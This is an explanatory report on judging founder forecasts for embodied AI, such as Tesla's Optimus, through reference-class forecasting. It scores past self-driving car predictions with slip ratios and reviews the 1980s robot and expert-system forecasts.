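# Forecasting the deployment of embodied AI from the record of self-driving cars, 1980s robots and other delayed technologies

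## What is a reference class, and what does it mean for a robot to be deployed?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a humanoid robot. The companies that build these machines often announce when they will arrive, and anyone planning around them has to decide how much to trust the dates. Part of the evidence is the record of earlier technologies whose makers also gave dates, especially self-driving cars, but also 1980s robots and expert systems (programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge).

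A fresh date came on 3 December 2026, when Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, spoke to shareholders about Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. As 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, Musk expects volume production around the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries to customers outside Tesla around the end of that year. This is a founder forecast, meaning a dated public prediction by someone who leads or owns the company that would fulfil it. (The person need not have founded anything.)

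One way to judge the date is to study the plan behind it. Tesla has a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year, and the first production-quality units came off it in October. But *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and the AI as reasons for the late-2027 target. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and output will depend on the part whose supply is weakest; Musk told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027. An analyst could guess how long each problem will take to solve and add up the guesses.

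The other way is to list the dates that company leaders gave for earlier machines and check how accurate those dates were, ignoring the hands and the gears.

### The outside view and the planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) separated the facts of the case at hand from the spread of outcomes in similar cases. They did this in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US military's research agency, which they published more widely in 1979. Forecasters now use "inside view" for prediction from the details of the case and "outside view" for prediction from the outcomes of similar cases. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and an outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in that class.

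People rely on the inside view even when they know many past outcomes. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after repeatedly missing earlier deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. They did not attribute it to wishful thinking alone, because it often occurs even when planners are penalized for underestimating.

Planners underestimate delays partly because they overlook how small risks combine. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Suppose a robot needs twenty components, each with an independent 95% chance of being ready on schedule. The chance that all twenty are ready is 0.95^20, or about 36%, but a planner who checks them one at a time will see no reason to worry. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding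 some slack to the schedule rarely fixes this, because the corrected estimate stays too close to the first guess.

General cynicism about schedules doesn't help much either. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) described people who believe that predictions like theirs are usually unrealistic but are still optimistic about their current task. Kahneman saw this first-hand in a team that set out to write a school curriculum in Israel, a story retold in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). The team's members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked their curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had already known this but had ignored it when making his own guess. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

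### Flyvbjerg's procedure

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Aalborg University, turned the outside view into a three-step method that civil servants can apply, now known as reference class forecasting. He set it out for the British Department for Transport in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004). The planner first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. The planner then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, using credible data on enough projects, normally at least ten. Finally, the planner places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg admitted that this last step requires some intuition, so it can let optimism back in.

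Kahneman and Tversky had offered a rule for this last step, in which forecasters start from the class average and move towards their own estimate only as far as their past accuracy justifies. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher can pick the better seller of any two manuscripts 80% of the time. That gives a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. The rule will almost never predict an outcome outside the historical range, which is a drawback if the new case is exceptional. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch the occasional exception only by wrongly declaring many ordinary cases exceptional too.

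The British version is simpler. Flyvbjerg had cost data for 46 rail projects, three of them British. From the spread of their overruns he derived uplifts, which are percentages to add to a cost estimate. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of staying within budget adds 40%, and one who wants an 80% chance adds 57%. A metro line estimated at £300 million therefore needs a budget of £420 million for a 50% chance and £471 million for an 80% chance. The guidance mistakenly prints £504 million for the 80% case, a figure that matches the 68% uplift Flyvbjerg's 2006 article gives for 90% confidence. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the successor to the 2004 work, notes that planners who take the inside view tend instead to add a fixed contingency, often 10%.

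Kahneman and Tversky said they had not tested their procedure systematically. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with the common alternatives on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, a study of large public projects, found that it does not lead to more accurate cost estimates. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, reviewed an update of the British data that covers 7,043 projects. They thought the analysis was rigorous and the method was still the best choice for early estimates, but they wanted a test on projects held back from the analysis and better evidence of how accurate forecasts since 2004 had been. The support for the method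 is therefore decent but incomplete, and it comes from familiar kinds of projects.

The 2004 uplifts also cover only cost overruns. Flyvbjerg lacked the data to do the same for delays, which are what matter for a founder's date. The update by De Reyck and colleagues does cover schedules, and its average overruns are modest, ranging from 4% for trains and other rolling stock to 32% for buildings. British information technology projects, taken alone, ran 78% over schedule.

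### Why technology is harder than railways

Flyvbjerg conceded that a fair reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He had 46 railways to compare, but a forecaster would struggle to list ten kinds of autonomous machine that have gone from the laboratory to mass use, and forecasters disagree about which of them a humanoid robot resembles. Kahneman and Tversky saw this problem with novel products and suggested comparing overruns instead of the number of years each product took. Overruns are comparable even between inventions whose development times may have nothing in common, because they reflect how realistic the planning was.

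Some projects also never finish. Flyvbjerg's classes contain only completed railways, so the uplifts don't account for abandoned lines. This omission may matter little for railways but could matter a lot for technology, as the example of the curriculum teams suggests.

It is also hard to say what counts as arrival. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of 1 August, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) blames many bad predictions on people who switch between quite different time scales without noticing. The meanings of words can change too. In a post a few weeks earlier, Brooks reviewed predictions he had made in 2018 and found that "flying car", which then meant a vehicle that both drives and flies, now means an electric helicopter with no wheels. A forecast about flying cars could therefore be marked right in one year and wrong in another.

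### Five stages of deployment

The remedy is to fix the milestones before looking at the dates. Driverless cars have got far enough to illustrate most of them.

| Stage | What it takes | Driverless-car example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The machine does the task under conditions its makers chose | A car on a freeway outside Munich, the subject of a talk that Brooks heard in 1987 |
| Supervised pilot | The machine does the task in ordinary surroundings while a person watches each one | Tesla taxis with a human driver on board or in a chase car behind, as Brooks described them in July 2026 |
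| Paid service with no person watching each machine | Customers pay, and staff step in only when something goes wrong | Waymo's taxis in San Francisco |
| Service in many places | The same service works in city after city | Waymo's growth from five major US cities in 2025 towards the ten it planned for 2026 |
| Mass use | The machine is a normal way of getting the job done | None yet: Waymo's licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco is tiny beside the number of cars there |

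People disagree most about where the second stage ends and the third begins, because of remote assistance, in which a distant person helps a machine that is stuck or unsure. Waymo has staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light during a power cut, others who answer passengers' calls, and gig workers who come out to shut a door left open. Brooks regards this as a watered-down version of what the industry promised. Waymo's service still fits the third stage, since these people intervene when needed rather than watching one car for a whole ride. But a reader who wants cars that need no help will say that the third stage has not arrived, and the choice of definition can change the date of a milestone by years.

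Companies can also move backwards within a stage. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, but kept selling rides in cities.

### Four clocks

Brooks's essay explains why the first and last rows of the table can be decades apart. Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, but neural networks did not take over image labelling until 2012. Hype spreads much faster. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on buses were for them.

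Deployment at scale starts only once engineers have a solid product. It typically takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware, because somebody has to build the supply chains and customer support. Brooks estimates that the last stage, reshaping an economy as domestic electricity and the shipping container did, takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

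So an entire industry has to be built between a laboratory result and a changed economy. The Munich car shows how long this can take. Thirty-nine years after that talk, driverless taxis are a business in a handful of American cities, but the American economy relies on human drivers much as it did then.

The durations deserve less trust than the distinction, because Brooks picked his examples rather than sampling systematically, and he is not a neutral source, having published sceptical predictions since 2018. When a reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that everyone in his examples had made the same mistake of thinking their own time was different. He was warning about a human tendency, which leaves open whether the cycles are getting shorter.

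### How to measure lateness

Once we have fixed a stage, we can measure lateness as a ratio, as Kahneman and Tversky's advice to compare overruns suggests. The slip ratio of a prediction is the time the milestone took, counted from the day of the prediction, divided by the time predicted. Say a founder announces in January 2020 that paid driverless service will begin in January 2022, and it begins in January 2026. The prediction allowed two years and the milestone took six, so the slip ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means on time, and anything below 1 means early. Kahneman's curriculum team took eight years, and its most cautious guess was 30 months, so its slip ratio is 3.2.

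The ratio overstates delays when the promised time is short. A founder who says six months and takes eighteen also scores 3, though the customer waited only one extra year. A founder who says ten years and takes fifteen scores 1.5, despite being five years late. It makes sense to record the delay in years alongside the ratio.

Many predictions have no final score yet. If a founder promised in January 2022 to deliver within two years, and nothing has arrived by January 2026, the ratio is at least 2 and still rising. An open case is a prediction like this one, whose milestone has not yet been reached, so only a minimum delay is known. Statisticians call such data censored.

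Leaving out open cases makes the record look better than it is. Suppose three predictions are made on the same day, each for two years ahead. One comes true after three years and another after four, for ratios of 1.5 and 2. The third is still open after six years, so its ratio is at least 3. The two finished cases average 1.75, but all three average at least about 2.17, and if the third machine never arrives, the average is undefined. The median of the three is 2 whatever happens to the third, which is a good reason to prefer medians here.

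Musk's date for Optimus is about thirteen months away, so it is also open and has not slipped so far. A slip ratio of 1 would put the first outside deliveries at the end of 2027, and a ratio of 3, for example, would put them in early 2030. A forecaster would also have to decide which stage of deployment Musk had promised, because a robot can reach a customer's factory and still have a Tesla engineer standing next to it.

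## How late were the predictions about self-driving cars?

Musk's date for Optimus is too recent to check, but many of the dates predicted for self-driving cars are old enough. Carmakers, technology companies and researchers have been predicting these cars since at least 1940. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues gathered predictions for the United States or the whole world and checked whether they had come true. The team, mostly from Clemson University, wanted to know how soon people who drive for a living might need retraining.

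Many of the predictions refer to a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, but a person has to take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel as long as it stays inside its operating domain, which is the places, speeds and weather it can handle. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a human driver could.

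### What the Clemson team found

The team searched three academic databases and a library of transport reports, which gave 2,421 records. They read 633 articles in full and found a prediction about passenger cars in 100 of them. Most of the 100 repeated a date from another source, so the team traced the dates to their origins. They found 43 sources containing 67 original timelines.

Six of the 67 predictions concern automated highways, an idea popular from the 1960s to the 1990s in which the road itself would help to control the cars. Another eight are about when the technology would be ready, 27 about when people could buy or use a self-driving car, and 26 about self-driving cars' share of the market. In the group of 27, the median horizon was six years. Seven of those predictions were ranges. The six-year median uses their early ends, and their late ends have a median of ten years. Researchers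 also expected Level 5 cars much later than Level 4 cars, with a median horizon of 13 years for Level 5 and 5 years for Level 4.

Agrawal and colleagues looked through newspapers and press releases from 2010 to 2022 for predictions by all the major companies working in the United States, and listed 36. They did not search systematically because companies had made too many predictions. The median horizon was 4.5 years for private cars, 3.5 years for ride-hailing, taxis and deliveries, and 1.5 years for the technology alone.

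Companies expected everything sooner than the researchers did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons: companies had money at stake, and outsiders knew less about the latest progress, so they relied on the history of earlier technologies. If the second reason is right, knowing less didn't make the outsiders' predictions worse. The dates they predicted were later and closer to the truth, though still too early. According to the team, every prediction that self-driving cars would be commercially available by September 2022 or earlier was wrong.

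The claim that everyone missed needs qualifying. The 36 company predictions are not a random sample, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that they may be biased. They are also not independent, since six come from Tesla and two of BMW's three describe the same plan. Many of the market-share predictions are for 2030 or 2050, so they had not come due by 2022. The abstract describes a failure of mass deployment, but most of the company promises were about first sales or the start of a taxi service, which are much earlier stages.

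Listing predictions in a table also leaves out how firmly each person spoke. Emerj's *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, a survey by an AI advisory firm, records the wording several executives used. Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan said the driverless car would "probably" come in 2025. Volvo's chief executive called a car that drives itself on the highway by 2021 an "ambition". Agrawal and colleagues list both as plain predictions.

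### Scoring the company promises again in 2026

Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of the 36 company predictions as missed. Four others are for 2030 or later. The remaining nine are all due by now, including one for 2020 that was already due when the team left it unmarked. That leaves 32 predictions to score in December 2026.

The table shows ten of those and one of the later four. The review gives only years, so the slip ratios use whole calendar years. "At least" marks an open case. Where a cell has two figures, the answer depends on what counts as arrival.

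| Who and when | Due | Stage promised | What had happened by December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | 2017 | Paid use of self-driving cars | Driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix from 2020 | Disputed: 1.6 for a taxi, at least 2.8 for a car on sale |
| Intel, 2012 | 2022 | Paid use of driverless cars | As above | Disputed: 0.8 for a taxi, at least 1.4 for a car on sale |
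| Ford, 2015 | 2020 | Paid use in set areas, from any maker | As above | Disputed: 1.0 for a taxi, at least 2.2 for a car on sale |
| BMW, 2016 | 2021 | Production of cars at Level 3 or above | Level 3 option in Germany from 2024 | Disputed: 1.6, or at least 2 |
| Nissan, 2016 | 2025 | Paid use of driverless cars | No such car on sale | Open: at least 1.1 |
| Honda, 2017 | 2020 | Mass production at Level 3 | 100 cars for lease in Japan in 2021 | Disputed: 1.3, or at least 3 |
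| Cruise, 2017 | 2019 | Service at scale in cities | Paid rides from 2022; owner General Motors disbanded it in 2024 | Abandoned |
| Ford and Argo AI, 2017 | 2021 | Level 4 cars in production for ride-hailing | Argo AI closed in 2022 | Abandoned |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2018 | 2020 | Paid use at Level 3 | On sale in Germany from 2022 | Disputed: 2, or at least 4 |
| Tesla, 2019 | 2020 | Driverless taxis run by Tesla owners | Tesla's own taxis in Austin, without monitors, from January 2026 | Disputed: 7 for Tesla's own taxis, at least 7 for owners' cars |
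| Zoox, 2022 | 2042 | The technology that deployment needs | Paid driverless rides in Las Vegas from August 2026 | Disputed: 0.2, or not yet due |

The scores assume that no company yet sells private buyers a car that needs nobody ready to take over, which seems to be right.

In 2015 Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, said he expected self-driving cars to be working in predefined areas by 2020. He didn't say they would be Fords. His prediction seems to have come true in October 2020, when Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, let the general public in Phoenix hail cars with nobody at the wheel. Agrawal and colleagues mention the Phoenix launch but still mark the prediction as missed, presumably because they had classed it as a prediction about cars for private buyers.

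The Level 3 cars are harder to judge. Honda leased only 100 cars in Japan, which isn't mass production. Mercedes did sell what it had promised, a car that lets the driver look away from the road, a few months before the review's cut-off. But at first the system worked only on German motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the driver had to stay awake and ready to take over. A German commuter who used it in motorway traffic would probably call it a self-driving car, but an American who expected the cars described in the headlines of 2016 would not.

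By a generous standard, a taxi counts as a car, one company's success counts for another's prediction, and Level 3 is enough. Four of the 32 promises then came true on time, eight came true late and 20 haven't come true. One or two of Tesla's vaguer promises about its software could count as either late or not yet true. The four on time are Intel's, Ford's from 2015, one by the parts supplier Continental about automated cars on motorways by 2025, and one by Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora. By a strict standard that makes none of these allowances, no promise came true on time, and the only one that came true late was that of the Chinese operator Pony.ai, which began volume production of its taxis in 2025, two years late.

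Urmson made two of the 36 predictions. In 2014, while he was at Google, he said his son would never need a driving licence because self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019. In 2019, he said there might be thousands of automated vehicles on the road by 2024, which was much more accurate.

The choice of marker affects the typical slip ratio much less than it affects the number of hits. If each open case counts at its minimum, the median over the 32 promises is about 2.1 for the generous marker and about 2.5 for the strict one. Tesla made two promises for the same year in which it announced them, which gives no finite ratio, so those two are ranked highest. Without Tesla's six promises, the median for the generous marker is still 2.0. Roughly half of the 32 promises took, or will take, more than twice as long as the company said.

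Even that figure is a lower bound, because the scores of open promises are still rising. Nissan's 2016 promise of a driverless car by 2025 scores only 1.1 so far because it came due just last year. The eight promises that were met late had a median delay of two and a half years, but that median excludes the 20 promises that are still open or dead.

Some companies withdrew their dates before missing them. According to Emerj, Ford's next chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and BMW and Daimler, the owner of Mercedes, began talking about 2024 for Level 4 cars. Scoring only the revised dates would be too lenient, since people had made plans around the first ones. Emerj later forecast that people in major cities would probably be able to hail some kind of automatic ride within a decade. That happened years before the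 decade was up, so not every prediction about these cars was too early.

### Predictions from before 1975

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list 31 predictions about self-driving cars in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay mainly about how soon AI could do nearly all human work. They grade 27 as overoptimistic, four as unknown and none as right. Only five of the 31 were made between 1940 and 1973.

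| Source | Made | Due | Slip ratio to the Phoenix taxis of 2020 | Slip ratio if cars must be on sale or widespread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magic Motorways*, a book by the designer Norman Bel Geddes | 1940 | 1960 | 4.0 | At least 4.3 |
| General Motors | 1956 | 1976 | 3.2 | At least 3.5 |
| The New York Times | 1960 | 1975 | 4.0 | At least 4.4 |
| Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | 1965 | 1985 | 2.8 | At least 3.1 |
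| A quarter of the AI experts in a survey | 1973 | 1993 | 2.4 | At least 2.7 |

These ratios are higher than most of those for the company promises, and the delays run to decades. But two of the five don't belong with the others. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do, which covers driving only by implication. And a quarter of the experts surveyed expected self-driving cars by 1993, but the other three quarters presumably didn't, so it is harsh to count the survey as a failed prediction by the field.

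Early forecasters who expected self-driving cars to need special roads were wrong about the technology as well as the date. Bel Geddes had designed General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair, which showed cars driving themselves along a vast system of highways. Agrawal and colleagues write that in 1997 the American government turned away from automated highways and towards cars with the intelligence on board.

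The biggest change between the two periods was in how far away forecasters thought self-driving cars were. Four of the five early predictions said twenty years and the fifth said fifteen. Jameson Wetmore, a technology researcher quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, said that at every point in the past fifty years somebody had predicted these cars were twenty years away. From 2012 onwards, the typical prediction in the Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list was about three years. The newer forecasters had better reasons for optimism, since their cars were already driving on public roads, but they still missed their dates.

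Three of the four predictions with unknown outcomes can now be judged. A US transportation secretary predicted 2025. In that year people could pay for driverless rides in several American cities, but almost everyone still drove, so the prediction was right for a taxi service but not for wide use. Jaguar Land Rover predicted 2024 but had no driverless car for its customers by the end of that year, although many of Waymo's taxis are Jaguars. Tesla missed its predicted date of 2023, and Musk made similar predictions nearly every year. Uber's prediction is for 2030, so it remains open.

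In grading their list of predictions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that some of the forecasters meant cars that were widespread or on sale. This assumption matters more than any single grade, because they concede that pilot taxi services would otherwise make some of the predictions true. The grade for Allyn-Feuer's own forecast also depends on a definition. He wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars would be nowhere near commercial by 2021, because of the long tail of unusual situations, and he counts this as a success. He was right about the carmakers he was answering, but wrong if a paid taxi service in Phoenix is commercial.

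Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expressed their doubts about driverless cars at a low point for the industry. Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving divisions, Argo AI had closed, and investors valued Waymo at only $30 billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that nobody was better placed to judge the technology than the companies and their investors, and that many of these had given up. It wasn't obvious to them that AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people even by 2043. Waymo has expanded a great deal since then. Investors were too pessimistic about the next three years, just as executives had been too confident in 2016, though it's still unclear whether AI will drive as cheaply as people.

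### How much driverless service there is now

Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. In September 2026 it began opening to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counts 13 metropolitan areas at the same time and notes that Waymo does not disclose the exact size of its fleets.

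The best figures come from California, where companies have to report to the state. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses the regulator's data to put Waymo at about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak in April. In the third quarter the cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, nearly half of them without a passenger. Hubbard can't tell from the data whether the fleet has outgrown demand or Waymo is using the empty cars to prepare for new areas.

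Driverless taxis reached their tenth large American city some time between January and August 2026. Brooks counted five with Waymo service in 2025, and taking the three September openings away from either Compton's or Herger's total leaves at least ten. Counting a city from its first rides is generous, because Waymo often starts with people who have signed up in advance. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, anyone could download the app and hail a car only from 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The service doesn't cover whole cities either. In late October, Waymo was still extending its Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

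Amazon's Zoox runs taxis with no human controls. It got permission from the national road safety agency in the summer and was to start charging in Las Vegas in mid-August, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). In September it added the city's airport, the first airport it served, according to Fox Business's *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). By mid-November it had carried nearly a million passengers over more than three million miles in four markets, according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). Many of those rides took place before it could charge.

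Zoox also shows how a cautious forecast can go wrong. The Zoox prediction in the Clemson sample, made in 2022, put the necessary technology 20 to 30 years away. That was so distant that Agrawal and colleagues recalculated their average without it. Four years later, the company was preparing to sell rides. The speaker may have meant something more ambitious than taxis in Las Vegas, but people whose predictions were too optimistic can also say they meant something different.

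Tesla's robotaxi service is growing fast from a small base. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026 (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). In June 2026 only about 20 of its cars were running without monitors, all in Austin. Texas then had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 from Waymo. In early September Tesla announced that its taxis had driven a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo was then about 200 million miles ahead (TechRadar, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*).

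Brooks said in July that every Tesla taxi had a driver on board or a chase car behind. That doesn't fit Tesla's account of its unsupervised miles, unless Tesla counts a car that is followed as unsupervised. If somebody follows each taxi, the service is still a supervised pilot, even if nobody is in the front seat. Tesla's later growth makes a chase car for every taxi less likely, but it is uncertain when the service moved to the next stage.

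The Clemson record leaves out predictions specific to other countries, so it misses China, the other large market. Baidu, the biggest Chinese operator, told investors it gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its smaller rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis by early 2026. Anyone who checks only American companies and cities will date the arrival of service in many places too late.

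### One prediction, several verdicts

Suppose somebody predicted in 2015 that driverless cars would arrive in five years. How late the prediction was depends on what counts as arrival. If it means that a member of the public can pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel, the prediction came true on time in Phoenix. If it means a service in ten large American cities, that happened in 2026, and the slip ratio is 2.2. If it means a car for sale that can drive its owner home while the owner sleeps, that hasn't happened yet, so the ratio is at least 2.2 and rising. If it means that most trips are driverless, the prediction is still far from coming true.

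All of these readings are defensible, but the third is probably what most people had in mind in 2015. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that "self-driving car" first meant a family car that took its owner wherever they wanted, with no driver on board or operating it remotely. The term has since come to mean a taxi service. The industry did deliver something valuable, but it appears to have been on time partly because the term changed meaning.

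### Does a car that asks for help drive itself?

Brooks's more basic objection is that even the taxis don't fully drive themselves. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he points to Waymo's remote staff and gig workers, whose jobs an ordinary taxi driver does alone. By this standard, nobody has yet kept the original promise, and every slip ratio that relies on a Waymo taxi is too low.

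Brooks's best evidence is the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars blocked several busy junctions. Waymo explained three days later that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a person first. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. Brooks concludes that Waymo didn't have enough people to keep its cars moving.

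Waymo's explanation also contains the closest thing to a reply. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and that it had introduced the checks as a precaution when the service was small. It was now changing the software to make the cars more decisive in a power cut. On this account, the human provides a second opinion, and the car could often have managed alone. Brooks thinks Waymo is removing a safety feature because it can't staff it. Both explanations could be true, and the cars' behavior in the next big power cut will be better evidence than either.

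Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or about four for every hundred rides, so at least 96 rides in a hundred had no such stop. A human taxi driver would be working for all 206 miles, which is a strong reason to say that the software does the driving and to place Waymo in the third stage, a paid service with no person watching each machine.

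But the intervention rate was the same in the second and third quarters, so the cars didn't come to need less help over that half-year. Since interventions increase with the miles driven, a fleet ten times the size would need about ten times as many. Brooks expects the intervention rate to decide whether these companies make money. In 刘's report, the finance chief of Pony.ai says that people comparing the prices of the cars overlook running costs such as remote operators and ground crews. So the objection is a stronger argument against a forecast of cheap driverless travel everywhere than against the claim that driverless taxis exist.

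Brooks doesn't apply his own standard in every case. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not be in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. This summer he agreed to count services like Waymo's, which use remote staff, and said the prediction was still safe, since Waymo can hardly grow from about ten cities to 50 in 2027. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area, and he still lists that prediction as undecided. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco sometimes have to walk a short distance to the car, but if remote help is allowed for this prediction too, most of them would say that the service arrived years ago.

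## What happened to the robots and expert systems promised in the 1980s?

A forecaster needs more cases than self-driving cars. The 1980s supply two, because many Americans then expected factory robots and expert systems to transform work within the decade. The two booms went wrong in different ways, though people often remember them as a single failure. The robots had almost no intelligence, and the expert systems were programs without bodies.

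### Forecasts of the robot stock in 1990

The typical industrial robot of the time was a fixed arm that repeated a programmed series of movements. It usually couldn't see or feel, so it failed if a part arrived in the wrong position. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), a study from an employment institute in Michigan, estimated that about 7,000 of these robots were working in American factories at the end of 1982. It also collected other people's forecasts for 1990 and added its own.

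The nearest count is from September 1991, when the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* put the American total at 37,000 robots. The last column of the table divides that count by each forecast.

| Forecaster | Robots expected in the US in 1990 | Actual count as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Wilson's survey of experts | 150,000 | 25% |
| Joseph Engelberger, president of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 | 25% |
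| Laura Conigliaro, an investment analyst | 122,000 | 30% |
| Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities | 94,000 to 95,000 | 39% |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 | 37% to 49% |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | 37% to 74% |

The count probably flatters the forecasters a little, because factories had several extra months to install robots.

Donald Smith and Richard Wilson ran their 1982 survey for the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds in the hope that their opinions converge. Between 36 and 60 people took part, and as many as 90% of them worked for companies that used robots. The figure of 150,000 may be Hunt and Hunt's own calculation from the survey's sales estimates, since elsewhere they say only that the survey implies well over 100,000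 robots in 1990 or 1991. With either figure, the experts expected roughly three or four times as many robots as there turned out to be.

Hunt and Hunt were the sceptics of the group, but the low end of their own forecast range was still 35% too high. They complained about press stories, including one that predicted America would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, when even the industry's optimists expected no more than 150,000 robots.

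Hunt and Hunt already had the data for a better forecast, because their first chapter describes how two earlier machines spread. The United States had 7,600 digital computers in 1961, about as many as it had robots in 1982, and 56,800 eight years later. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, went from 8,100 in 1965 to 26,700 in 1973. Assuming that robots would spread like one or the other would have given a range of about 27,000 to 57,000, and the actual number was well within it. Hunt and Hunt used the two cases to argue against wilder forecasts, but then assumed that robots would grow by 30% to 40% a year, faster than either machine had averaged. Two cases are a very small reference class, so the good fit is partly luck. Still, Hunt and Hunt made much the same mistake as Kahneman's curriculum expert, who knew how long other teams had taken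 and ignored it.

The forecasts also looked good for three years. Shipments rose from 3,060 robots in 1983 to 6,209 in 1985, according to the trade association's figures in the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987). If all of those robots went to American factories and stayed there, the stock reached about 21,400 by the end of 1985. Steady growth towards 150,000 required about 22,100 by then, so even the most optimistic forecast was nearly on schedule. Shipments then levelled off at 6,219 in 1986, and some people in the industry expected them to fall by as much as 30% in 1987.

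### General Motors

Much of the boom depended on General Motors, which made up 40% of the robot market, according to Tech Monitor. The company had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. Hunt and Hunt noted that it intended to install nearly two thirds of these after 1985, and that the largest group, 5,000 robots, would assemble parts. Only 17 of its robots did assembly in 1980. Robots could not yet do most assembly work reliably at a reasonable cost, so the plan relied on technology that engineers still had to develop.

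Roger Smith, who became chief executive of General Motors in 1981, wanted to catch up with Japanese carmakers by replacing workers with machines. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* says the company announced a "factory of the future" in 1982, with 4,000 robots in Saginaw, Michigan. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of Smith's whole plan at $40 billion to $45 billion, including new car models as well as automation.

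The plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, opened in 1985 with plans for 260 robots and 4,500 workers (Los Angeles Times, *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory*, 1985). IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) repeats an eyewitness account by the car industry analyst Maryann Keller. Robots sprayed paint on each other, and the line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults. Computers sent wrong instructions, so cars got body parts meant for other cars.

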